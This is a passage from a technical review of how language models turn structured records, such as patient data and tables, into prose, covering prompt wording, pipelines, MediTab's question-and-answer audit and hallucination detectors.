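Most prompts for this task include a general warning against adding anything, but it doesn't seem to be enough. In the ToTTo experiment, the Llama 2 models kept adding content despite being instructed to use only the information in the table. In the basketball experiment, Llama calculated individual players' points against instructions and got many numbers wrong. Kochelka and colleagues tried a stronger instruction, to treat every input fact as authoritative, but the average score barely changed. Warnings may still help, since the ToTTo and basketball experiments didn't test a prompt without one.

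Instructions about particular cases look more promising, because they specify what the model would otherwise have to guess. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such instructions at three hospitals in Taiwan. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts nurses' end-of-shift handover notes, with a separate prompt for each section, such as laboratory results, wounds and operations.

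Six of these prompts include a fixed sentence for an empty section, such as "No surgical records available." This wording is well chosen because it describes the records, not the patient. A nurse who reads "no wound assessment records available" knows to check for wounds, whereas "no wounds" would suggest that someone had already checked.

A model can confuse "none found" with "not recorded" even when the prompt gives it a fixed sentence to use. Under the prompt for examination reports, the model must summarise findings from the past 24 hours, emphasise significant abnormal results, and write "No examination reports available" if "such findings" are unavailable. A model that takes this literally could write that sentence when a report exists but everything in it is normal. It is safer to leave this decision to the program that fetches the data. That program can check whether the database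 returned any reports, print the fixed sentence if there are none, and call the model only if there is something to summarise.

A prompt for the patient record could apply the same principle to each kind of value:

> Rewrite this record as one paragraph for a doctor. Mention every field once. "False" means the patient does not have the condition, so say she does not have it. "Null" means nobody recorded an answer, so say the record does not show it. Copy all numbers exactly, with their units. Do not add causes, dates, severity or treatments.

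The instruction to mention every field is meant to keep the model from omitting values that look like nothing to report, such as zero lymph nodes. The prompt's last sentence names the kinds of content that models tend to add when they connect facts into prose. This prompt is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has measured how much each sentence helps.

Example texts in the prompt can also show the model what to do, but the evidence on them is limited. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, GPT-4 made fewer errors with cleaned examples than with the originals, but the errors were too few to rule out chance. The result still gives some reason to check examples as carefully as training texts. An example that skips a false field may also teach the model to skip false fields. For the patient record, a good example would pair a record containing a true field, a false field, a null and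 a zero with a text that mentions all four. Its values should differ clearly from those of real patients, so that a copied value is easy to spot.

### Splitting a long record

The nursing system also splits the patient's record. For each section, it fetches the relevant data from the hospital's databases and sends only those data to the model with the section's prompt. The program then combines the sections the model has written. The prompt for the wound section doesn't include blood glucose readings, so the model can't confuse the two. The same approach would reduce leakage from a schema definition, because each prompt would need only the explanations for its own fields.

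Splitting the input helps most when a model handles long inputs badly. When Sundararajan and colleagues repaired the ToTTo tables, they limited long ones to 20 rows and 10 columns, and the two smaller models still struggled at that size. The benefit is probably modest for the strongest models. Osuji and colleagues found that these models got only moderately worse as inputs grew to 69 facts.

Splitting also has drawbacks. A field can lose the context that explains it. For example, "arms" is easier to understand next to a list of cancer drugs than in a group with the patient's age and sex. Related facts, such as a drug and the side effect it caused, may end up in different paragraphs. A later step that merges the pieces into one text can introduce new errors. Headings avoid this problem in a nursing note, but they are less suitable where the result has to be a single paragraph.

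### Combining rules with a model

A program can first write a correct but stiff text, and a model can then improve the style. This should combine the accuracy of templates with the fluency of a model, but how well it works depends heavily on the model.

The best comparison comes from a competition in which research teams turned sets of two to seven triples into text. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) report crowdworkers' ratings of the texts on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for six of the English systems on facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each average covers 540 texts.

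| How the system writes | Nothing left out | Nothing added | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.72 | 5.47 | 4.81 |
| Rules, then T5 (0.2 billion parameters) | 4.59 | 4.50 | 5.25 |
| Rules, then Mistral 7B | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.73 |
| Rules, then Mixtral 8x7B | 5.75 | 5.50 | 5.89 |
| Flan-T5 orders the facts, then GPT-4 writes | 5.33 | 5.62 | 6.12 |
| Mistral 7B without rules | 5.44 | 5.38 | 5.82 |

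The system with rules and Mixtral, which also adds retrieved material to the prompt, was as accurate as the purely rule-based program and much more fluent. The system with rules and a tiny T5 model scored more than a point lower than rules alone on omissions and almost a point lower on additions. A weak model can evidently introduce errors into a correct draft. But each team wrote its own rules, so the model isn't the only difference between these systems.

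Small differences in the table mean little. A program that only applies rules can hardly invent facts, yet raters gave it 5.47 out of 7 for avoiding additions. They may have been reluctant to give full marks, or they may have marked down clumsy sentences on every question. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, the rule-based program's score for avoiding additions fell to 5.00, while the system with rules and Mixtral scored 5.81. Rules written for one database may not fit another, which is a drawback for anyone with many different tables.

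*DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that scored highest for adding nothing. A small model, Flan-T5, puts the facts in order and groups them into sentences. GPT-4 and Mistral then write the text from this plan, which was meant to limit hallucination by giving the writing model fixed content.

The plan may have helped with additions, although the system's lead over the next three isn't statistically significant. But it left out significantly more than both the rule-based program and the system with rules and Mixtral. Huidrom and colleagues looked at the intermediate steps and found that Flan-T5 sometimes dropped facts while ordering them, so those facts never reached GPT-4. They didn't count how often this happened, so other omissions may have come from the writing step.

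A simple check would catch this kind of loss. The input and the plan are both lists of facts, so a program can compare them before any writing begins and put back whatever is missing. Likewise, if a model decides the order of the fields in a patient record, a program can confirm that all eight are still there, which is much easier than finding the eight facts in a finished paragraph.

The competition used only positive facts, so none of these systems had to handle a "no" or an empty field. A model that polishes template sentences could delete "the record does not show whether the patient is allergic to penicillin" because it sounds awkward, or shorten it to "no known allergy". The polishing prompt should therefore tell the model to keep every negative statement and every "not recorded".

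### Values that bypass the model

It may be safest not to give some values to a model at all. The developers of the Taiwanese nursing system concluded this about vital signs. At first, Gemini received each patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and other readings from the past eight hours and put them in order. During testing, it sometimes added an average body temperature that nobody had recorded.

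The average might have been correct, but a nurse could mistake it for a measurement, and an average can hide a fever that lasted an hour. Chen and colleagues reworded the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm every note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so the system now displays the vital signs directly from the database.

They kept the model for other parts of the note, and it seemed to them more reliable at picking out important findings from radiology and examination reports, but they didn't measure the accuracy of the texts. From October to December 2024, nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Nobody recorded why, so the edits could have been anything from corrections of errors to matters of taste.

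Ordinary software sorts numbers perfectly, so the hospitals lost nothing by using it instead of the model for that step. The patient record could be handled the same way. A program could print the age, tumour size and number of positive nodes in a small table, and the model would write only about the fields that need words. If the result has to be continuous prose, the model could write placeholders such as `[tumour_size]`, and a program could replace them with the recorded values. The model could still leave out the tumour or describe it wrongly, but it could not change 2.5 cm to 3.5 cm.

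## How does a question-and-answer audit work, and what did it catch?

Even a careful prompt lets some errors through, so someone has to check the finished text against the record. A person can do this for a hundred patients but hardly for ten thousand. In a question-and-answer audit, a model reads the text without seeing the record and answers a question about each field. A program then compares the answers with the recorded values. Wang and colleagues built such an audit into MediTab and published its prompts, scoring formula and results.

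### How MediTab's audit runs

1. GPT-3.5 writes a text from the linearised row.
2. A program gives the text to a question-answering model, together with a question about one field. If the field holds a word or a number, the model has to state its value. If it is a yes/no field, the question is "Is {feature_name} present in the above paragraph?", and the model chooses between "yes" and "no".
3. The program compares the answer with the value in the record and calculates a score between 0 and 1.
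4. If the score is too low, the program adds the field to a list of missed fields. Wang and colleagues don't give the threshold.
5. GPT-3.5 receives its earlier text with the missed fields added at the end, and paraphrases the whole.

UnifiedQA-v2 answers the audit's questions about text that GPT-3.5 wrote, so the audit is a cross-check, although the paper describes it as a self-check in which a language model reflects on its output. Using a second model helps because UnifiedQA-v2 has no particular tendency to repeat GPT-3.5's mistakes. UnifiedQA-v2 is also small; the main text gives its size as 3 billion parameters, while a footnote names a version with 770 million.

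### The score

The score depends on the edit distance $D$, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the lengths of the recorded value and the answer, the score is

$$\hat D = 1-\frac{D}{\max(l_1,l_2)}.$$

Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. Three very different answers score exactly halfway between:

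| Recorded value | Answer | Edits | Length of the longer string | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.0 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 48 | 49 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Answering "48" where the record has "48.0" is harmless, but "49" is the wrong age and "negative" is the opposite of what the record shows. No threshold can separate the harmless answer from the two errors.

Some wrong answers score higher than correct ones. If the record has "female", the correct answer "woman" scores 0.33 and the wrong answer "male" scores 0.67. For a tumour size of 2.5, "2.5 cm" scores 0.5 and "3.5" scores 0.67. A wrong digit lowers the score less in a longer number, because each digit counts equally. If a laboratory value of 172.385 becomes 772.385, the score is 0.86.

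Whether the formula catches a reversed meaning depends on how the table stores the value. In a yes/no field, "yes" against "no" scores 0, so any sensible threshold catches the error. Errors are easier to miss in fields that hold words, because opposites often share most of their letters. "Normal" against "abnormal" scores 0.75, so an audit that accepts "48" for "48.0" would also accept a normal test result where the record has an abnormal one.

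### What the checker has to understand

For yes/no fields, the wording of the question is a bigger problem than the score. If the text correctly states "she does not have diabetes" and the question is "Is diabetes present in the paragraph?", a model could reasonably answer "yes" because the word is there, and the program would then flag a correct sentence. Worse, if the text wrongly denies that a patient has high blood pressure, the checker could answer "yes" because the paragraph mentions it, and the error would pass. Asking "Does the patient have diabetes?" would remove the ambiguity.

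This probably affects MediTab less than it would other systems, because MediTab drops false fields from the row, so a faithful text contains few denials. In a system that writes out every false field, the question could get a wrong answer for almost every text.

The checker must also handle negation correctly. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested the UnifiedQA-v2 family on this, using Wikipedia paragraphs that contain a negation. Crowdworkers wrote questions about what the negated statement implies. They also made three edited versions of each paragraph, one that rephrases the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. A model counts as consistent on a question if it answers correctly for all four versions.

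| | Correct answers | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA-v2, 770 million parameters | 61.7% | 23.1% |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 3 billion parameters | 69.4% | 34.9% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Always giving the most common answer would be right 47.8% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues also looked at 1,080 pairs of paragraphs in which removing the negation changes the correct answer. The larger model changed its answer for only 43.5% of these pairs.

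These questions are much harder than whether a patient has diabetes. One is whether the politician Benjamin Disraeli would have liked a biography about his middle-class childhood. The checker's error rate in MediTab was therefore probably lower, and a current model would do better still. But the results are a reason not to assume this checker would detect every dropped "not".

Ravichander and colleagues found that after training on their questions, the smaller model almost never answered "don't know", even where that was correct. MediTab's questions don't offer this option. If a text leaves out a laboratory value, the checker may give a different number from the same paragraph. In one printed lung cancer row, bilirubin is 18.5 and a liver enzyme is 17.9. If the text omitted the bilirubin and the checker answered with the enzyme value, the score would be 0.5, the same as for "48" against "48.0".

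### Auditing the faulty patient text

The faulty rewrite of the fictional patient's record gets her diabetes, tumour size and penicillin allergy wrong, adds lisinopril and omits her lymph nodes. The table shows the results MediTab's audit would give if the checker read the text without mistakes.

| Field | Record | Checker's answer | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age | 58 | 58 | 1 | passes |
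| sex | female | woman | 0.33 | probably flagged, although correct |
| hypertension | yes | yes | 1 | passes |
| treatment_arm | paclitaxel | paclitaxel | 1 | passes |
| tumour_size | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.67 | depends on the threshold |
| positive_nodes | 0 | a guess, such as 58 | 0 | flagged |
| diabetes | no | yes | 0 | flagged, if the program asks |
| penicillin_allergy | null | no | – | no value to compare |
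| (no field) | – | – | – | no question about lisinopril |

The audit is sure to flag only the omitted lymph nodes. It can't find the lisinopril, because every question is based on a field and no field lists the drug. It has no recorded answer for the penicillin allergy.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the program goes through every column of the table or only the linearised row. If it goes through every column, its questions include one about diabetes, and the wrong answer exposes the error. If it uses only the row, it misses the error because diabetes isn't listed there. We can't tell which method it uses from the cancer texts printed in the paper. One of them names five drugs that are missing from the row, but it probably shows the text before the audit, because it also omits the patient's tumour size, weight and height, which the audit should have restored.

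### Scores before and after correction

Wang and colleagues report the average score for each of their seven cancer datasets, before and after the rewrite.

| Dataset | Before correction | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer 2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Breast cancer 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Lung cancer 1 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
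| Lung cancer 2 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Lung cancer 3 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Every dataset improved, but an average of 0.66 doesn't mean that 66% of the fields are right, because correct values can lose points when they are written differently. The printed row from the third breast cancer trial has eight filled fields, six of them whole numbers written with ".0", such as an age of 64.0. A text that stated all eight correctly but left off every ".0" would average only 0.61. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They read through the texts and found many values that GPT-3.5 had reworded with a similar meaning.

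The average is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most. In a table with 48 columns, writing "negative" for "positive" in one field lowers the text's average by about 0.01.

Some of the gain probably comes from matching the table's wording, not from better accuracy. The rewrite prompt contains the missed fields exactly as they appear in the row, so GPT-3.5 is likely to copy them. If the first text has "woman" and the program adds `sex: female` to the prompt, the rewritten text may well have "female", and the score rises from 0.33 to 1 although nothing was wrong. Something similar seems to have happened in a printed example, where the first text describes a patient on "Oxaliplatin and 5-fluorouracil/Leucovorin along with Cetuximab" and the corrected text joins the three with plus signs, as the table does.

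Wang and colleagues report only average scores, which can't show how many real errors the audit found. To find out, someone would have to count the fields the checker flagged and how many of those were actually wrong or missing.

Correction often failed to restore missing laboratory values. In the lung cancer datasets, GPT-3.5 left out many of these values, and even after several attempts it didn't fit them all into a text of reasonable length. The third lung cancer trial, which has nine laboratory columns, also has the lowest scores. An audit can detect the omissions, but if the same model writes another paragraph, it still has to fit all the values into a similar length.

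### What the rewrite can repair

Suppose the audit of the faulty patient text flags the tumour size and the lymph nodes. After the schema definition, the rewrite prompt would then read:

> Please paraphrase the following in natural language.
>
> This 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes is in the paclitaxel arm of the trial. Her tumour measures 3.5 cm. She has no allergy to penicillin and takes lisinopril for her blood pressure. tumour_size: 2.5; positive_nodes: 0

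GPT-3.5 can easily add the lymph nodes because its input now includes the missing fact and nothing contradicts it. The loop is good at repairing this kind of error.

The prompt contains two values for the tumour, 3.5 cm and 2.5 with no unit, and doesn't show which is right. The full row would settle this, but it is no longer in the prompt. The model may use the newer value, keep the older one or describe two tumours.

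The lisinopril will probably stay, because the prompt doesn't tell the model to delete anything and the earlier text is now the material to paraphrase. A model that follows the instruction well will keep the drug, even though the statement about it doesn't match the record.

Even if the audit had flagged the diabetes, the rewrite might not have removed it, because MediTab's linearisation has no way to write a false field. Adding the bare name "diabetes" to the prompt would confirm the error. Adding `diabetes: false` would give the model two contradictory statements to combine, as with the tumour.

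Wang and colleagues give two examples of corrected texts, and the main fault in both was omission. The original text about a colorectal cancer patient left out all his adverse effects, and the rewrite restored thrombosis, hypersensitivity, infarction and diarrhoea. It also added "a risk of bowel perforation". The table has a yes/no column for bowel perforation, not the risk of it, so the model may have turned an event into a possibility. Another round of the audit would probably miss this, because bowel perforation is "present in the above paragraph" whether it is described as an event or a risk.

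The other example comes from the third lung cancer trial. The first text gave no laboratory values, only words such as "elevated", "low" and "abnormal" for the blood counts. The rewrite included all nine values, as well as four drugs and several side effects that the first text omitted.

The first text called the patient "relatively young", presumably because of the rescaled age. This rewrite also removed that phrase and gave the age as 0.429 years instead. So the loop can remove an unsupported phrase if a recorded value replaces it, but no recorded value could replace lisinopril.

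We can't judge other correction loops by this one, because many of them give the model the source again and tell it what is wrong.

### Checking for omissions and checking for additions

An audit can find what the text leaves out by starting from the record, but it has to start from the text to find what the text adds. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) illustrates this with two earlier audits for summaries.

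According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, FEQA takes questions only from the generated text and looks for the answers in the source, while QuestEval also takes questions from the source and looks for the answers in the text. Questions from the text measure precision (the share of the text that the source supports), and questions from the source measure recall (the share of the source that the text covers). MediTab's audit measures only recall.

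*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) adapted the two-way method to structured data. In one example, the record contains two facts: James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena, and he died of peritonitis. A faulty text garbles his name and adds that he died in California. The system generates the question "Where did james patson die?" from this text and looks for the answer in the record. The record has no answer, so the question scores 0. In the patient example, a question about what she takes for her blood pressure would expose the lisinopril in the same way.

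They also replaced the usual exact-word comparison of answers with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. BERTScore can match "French" to a record that gives France as the place of birth. This solves the problem of "woman" and "female", but perhaps not that of "positive" and "negative", since opposites appear in similar contexts and a language model may represent them similarly.

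On short inputs, the scores from Rebuffel and colleagues agreed fairly well with people's ratings of whether a text conveyed the right meaning (a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier measure). On Wikipedia biographies, whose tables are about ten times larger, the correlation was only 0.18. No other measure they tested had a statistically significant correlation there, but 0.18 is still far too weak for checking individual texts.

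Their method may also be worse than MediTab's at finding some omissions. The model that generates questions about the data was trained on questions about human descriptions, so its questions are probably mostly about facts people tend to mention. MediTab's program works from a list of fields, so it would generate a question about zero positive lymph nodes just as it would about age.

Newer evidence supports going through a list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on notes of medical consultations. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such judges commercially. The test used 500 pairs of notes, and the two notes in each pair differ by a single error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered fact.

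Eight judges that read the whole note at once scored the flawed version lower in 79 to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% of the pairs with omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look at. Detection improved when they had a model list the facts of the consultation and then checked each one against the note. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the flawless ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight judges.

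Another judge in the study worked much like MediTab's audit. It extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and checked whether the note contained them. Unlike the whole-note judges, it was better at finding omissions than added or altered content, as expected from a check that starts from the source.

Records are easier to audit than consultations because nobody has to extract the facts first. The fields already form a complete list, so an audit can miss one only if the program skips it.

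Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't measure invented information. They write that measures exist for whether the original information is present, but "measuring the creation of new, false information remains an open problem". The two-way audits at least attempt this. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) still describes the evaluation of faithfulness as an open problem. Its manual check has the opposite gap from MediTab's, since it covers errors stated in the texts but doesn't measure what the texts leave out.

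### Did the audit improve predictions?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the audit improved MediTab's predictions. They trained the predictor on three versions of the data: plain name-value text, GPT-3.5's paraphrases, and audited paraphrases.

They report two measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is how often the predictor gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't, across all such pairs. PR-AUC summarises what share of the patients flagged by the predictor really had the outcome, as the threshold for flagging varies. The table compares the paraphrases before and after the audit. The numbers of patients in the rarer outcome group are estimates from the published sizes and proportions.

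| Dataset | Test patients | In the rarer outcome group | ROC-AUC, unaudited | ROC-AUC, audited | PR-AUC, unaudited | PR-AUC, audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer 1 | 775 | 54 | 0.620 | 0.617 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| Breast cancer 2 | 199 | 4 | 0.753 | 0.876 | 0.083 | 0.135 |
| Breast cancer 3 | 331 | 63 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.481 | 0.476 |
| Colorectal cancer | 594 | 71 | 0.691 | 0.705 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
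| Lung cancer 1 | 118 | 7 | 0.737 | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Lung cancer 2 | 321 | 144 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Lung cancer 3 | 11 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that audited text improves performance the most. It had a higher ROC-AUC than unaudited text in five of the seven datasets, but a higher PR-AUC in only three.

The largest gains come from the smallest groups. The third lung cancer trial has 11 test patients, seven with the outcome and four without, which makes 28 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The ROC-AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.929, which means that the predictor ranked 26 of these pairs correctly instead of 25.

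In the second breast cancer trial, only about four test patients had the outcome, so each accounts for about a quarter of the ROC-AUC. The gain of 0.123 could come from one of them moving up past half the patients without the outcome in the ranking. Without these two trials, the average gain falls from 0.025 to 0.003.

Retraining the predictor might change the results by more than auditing the text does. The paper's main results give an ROC-AUC of 0.725 for the first lung cancer trial, and a later table gives 0.822 for a retrained model that appears to have the same set-up. The comparison of audited and unaudited text has one figure per dataset and no margin of error.

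The second lung cancer trial is the best evidence for the audit. It has by far the most patients in the rarer group, both measures improved, and its 41 columns contain many values that a rewrite could omit. But the gain of 0.019 in ROC-AUC could still be due to chance.

### Why good predictions don't require faithful text

Even a large and certain gain in prediction would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because false sentences can improve prediction if they differ between patients with different outcomes. For example, if GPT-3.5 wrote "takes lisinopril" about every patient with high blood pressure, the sentence would be false for many of them but would carry the same information as the hypertension field.

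Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber found in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* that some invented content has little effect on a trained model. They trained models to extract certain kinds of facts from text, such as birth dates. When Llama 2 added invented information of other kinds to the training texts, the models found 91% of the correct facts, down from 93%.

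By contrast, the share fell by 19 to 20 percentage points for single sentences and 39 for whole documents when the training texts contained extra facts of the kind the models were supposed to extract, but the lists of correct answers lacked them. Rogulsky and colleagues created the single-sentence mismatch in two ways, by deleting correct answers and by adding an unrelated text to each example, and the two had almost the same effect. No model wrote the extra facts, so this isn't a direct test of rewriting. But it suggests that accuracy mainly reflects errors that matter to the prediction. For example, an invented drug with no bearing on survival could appear in thousands of texts without lowering accuracy.

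Unfaithful text may sometimes improve predictions. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had language models describe molecules from their chemical formulas, written as strings of characters. Most of the descriptions agreed poorly with reference texts. Other models then used these descriptions to predict properties such as toxicity. Falcon3-Mamba reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.537 with GPT-4o's descriptions and 0.455 with factual descriptions from a chemical database.

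This is weak evidence that hallucination helps, since 0.455 is worse than guessing and 0.537 is barely better. For the other six models, factual descriptions gave a higher average than any of the three sets of model-written descriptions in the main comparison. Still, the experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that a predictor's score can rise while its input becomes less accurate.

Wang and colleagues argue that their low audit scores are less serious than they look because training on the paraphrases improved the predictor. This is a reasonable defence unless people will also read the texts.

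## How reliably do models detect these errors?

MediTab's question-answering checker is one kind of detector, meaning a model or program that looks for errors in a text. Detectors can fail in two ways, by missing real errors and by flagging correct sentences. Recall is the share of real errors that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is high only if both are high:

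$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

### A judge with a prompt

The simplest detector is a general language model prompted with the record, the text and an instruction such as "List every statement that the record doesn't support." The model returns a verdict, a score or a list of faulty passages. Because it has both the record and the text, it could in principle find an omitted field, an invented drug or a reversed "no".

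Judges of this kind are poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues found this for notes of medical consultations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found it for chains of reasoning with deliberately inserted flaws, where omissions were the hardest flaw for both models and people to detect. For a record, one remedy is to have the judge check the fields one at a time.

### An entailment model run in both directions

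One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a first text, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned a small NLI model into a detector:

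1. A program turns each fact in the data into a short sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub".
2. The NLI model takes the generated text as the premise and one of these sentences as the hypothesis. If entailment isn't the most probable result, the fact counts as omitted. The program repeats this for every fact.
3. The model then takes all the fact sentences together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. If this check fails, the text contains something that the data don't support.

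In the faulty patient text, the second step should catch the missing lymph nodes and the third should catch the lisinopril. The reversed diabetes field should fail both steps, because the record's "she does not have diabetes" doesn't follow from the text, and the text doesn't follow from the record. The detector would report this reversal as an omission and a hallucination, the same result it would give for a text that skips one field and invents something unrelated.

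A printed example suggests that the NLI model's separate score for contradiction doesn't solve this. The text invites readers to bring their kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area and doesn't mention what kind of place it is. The model gave an 87% probability that this text contradicts "Blue Spice is a pub".

On restaurant descriptions, Dušek and Kasner's detector agreed with a hand-written checking program in 91% of cases. Agreement fell to 85% when every fact used one generic template, "The [field] of [subject] is [value]". On more varied texts about many subjects, the detector agreed with crowdworkers in over 75% of cases. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the detector to be right in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the others, so its accuracy is probably higher than these agreement rates.

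Negative values caused some of the detector's apparent errors. When the data listed a restaurant as not family-friendly and the text called it "adult-only", the detector flagged the text. Dušek and Kasner list this as a problem with interpreting values, but the flag is defensible, since a restaurant can be a poor choice for children without banning them. Anyone using the detector also needs to decide in advance how to handle null fields. If the template for a null is "the record does not show whether she is allergic to penicillin", the detector will report an omission whenever a text leaves the allergy out.

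### Agreement among repeated samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't need a source to check against. It assumes that well-grounded claims will tend to recur when a model repeats a task, while invented ones will vary. In the version Niu and colleagues tested, the model that wrote the text writes three more from the same input. GPT-3.5 checks each sentence of the first text against the three new ones, and the program combines the results into a verdict on the whole text.

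SelfCheckGPT would probably catch the lisinopril if the other three texts name a different drug or none. It would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, such as reading every null as "no". It also can't find omissions, because it checks only the sentences in the text. The method makes most sense when there is no source to check against. A rewritten record does have a source, and SelfCheckGPT doesn't use it, even though it is the best available evidence.

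### Small trained detectors

Developers can also train a small model to detect errors. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model with 8 billion parameters that takes a document and a single claim, labels the claim as faithful or hallucinated, and explains why. To train it, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for public examples and kept the examples with a correct label and a useful explanation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels and explanations that helped an untrained model reach the correct label.

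FaithLens had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 86.4 across 12 test sets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 scored higher, 89.2 to 86.8, on the test set drawn from RAGTruth, the collection that includes the restaurant overviews. RAGTruth also contains answers to questions and news summaries, so even this result is only weak evidence of how well the models detect errors in text written from records.

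FaithLens gives the same label to claims that contradict the document and claims the document doesn't mention, so it can flag a reversed "no" but can't distinguish it from invented content. It checks only claims that appear in the text, so it doesn't detect omissions. Someone could check for omissions by supplying the rewritten text as the document and a template sentence for each field as the claim, but the published scores wouldn't apply to that use. *HAD* (2025) trains detectors that treat omission as a separate type of error.

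The table summarises what each design can find.

| Detector | Omission | Addition | Reversed "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the whole text at once | Often missed | Yes | Yes |
| Entailment in both directions | Yes, and it names the field | Yes, but it doesn't locate the sentence | Yes, but it looks like an omission plus an addition |
| Repeated samples | No | Only if it varies between samples | Only if it varies between samples |
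| FaithLens | No, unless someone reverses the inputs | Yes | Yes, with the same label as an addition |

In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) had annotators mark omissions, additions and repetitions in 30 texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from triples. The annotators found 26 additions and 13 omissions.

### Five detectors on the restaurant overviews

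Niu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of detectors for this task, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They held out the overviews of 150 venues and tested how well five detectors could tell which ones contained an error. One detector had two models question each other to expose inconsistencies. Another was a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had trained on the rest of their annotated texts.

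| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 65.1% | 95.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 64.3% | 100% | 78.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 68.2% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Two models in cross-examination | 68.0% | 76.7% | 72.1% |
| Trained Llama 2 13B | 85.4% | 91.0% | 88.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo's perfect recall is weak evidence that it can detect errors, because a detector that flags every text also has perfect recall. The precision of such a detector equals the share of texts that are faulty. That share was 68.6% in the full collection of overviews, while GPT-4 Turbo's precision was only 64.3%. The 150 venues must therefore have had a slightly smaller share of faulty overviews than the full collection, and GPT-4 Turbo probably flagged nearly all of them. GPT-3.5, SelfCheckGPT and the two models in cross-examination were also barely more precise than flagging everything,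 so their flags were little help in deciding which overviews to trust.

The trained Llama 2 did far better, but it had learned from the same kind of text, labeled by the same annotators. Its F1 was also much lower on the other two tasks, at 68.2% for answers to questions and 59.1% for news summaries.

Finding the faulty passage was harder than judging the whole text. Niu and colleagues compared the marked passages character by character and found that only 17.9% of the text GPT-4 Turbo marked in the overviews was faulty. The trained detector was more precise, at 56.5%, but it found only about half of the faulty text.

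An imperfect detector can still help choose between texts. Niu and colleagues took 450 inputs from all three tasks, each with one text by Llama 2 7B and one by Mistral 7B. When they picked one at random, it contained an error in 52.4% of cases. Accepting only texts in which the trained detector found no errors lowered this rate to 19.3%, but left 122 inputs with no acceptable text.

Current models are probably much better detectors than GPT-4 Turbo was. GPT-5.2's score of 89.2 on RAGTruth is evidence of this, but the model judged single claims, which is easier than checking a whole overview for any error.

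### Detectors and the word "not"

An audit of patient records has to handle many negated sentences, such as "she does not have diabetes". In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested whether hallucination detectors work as well on such sentences as on positive ones. They took examples from existing tests of hallucination detection and had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each, so that faithful statements became hallucinations and vice versa. The 1,950 pairs that remained after automatic checks and a reading by the researchers make up the NegHalu dataset.

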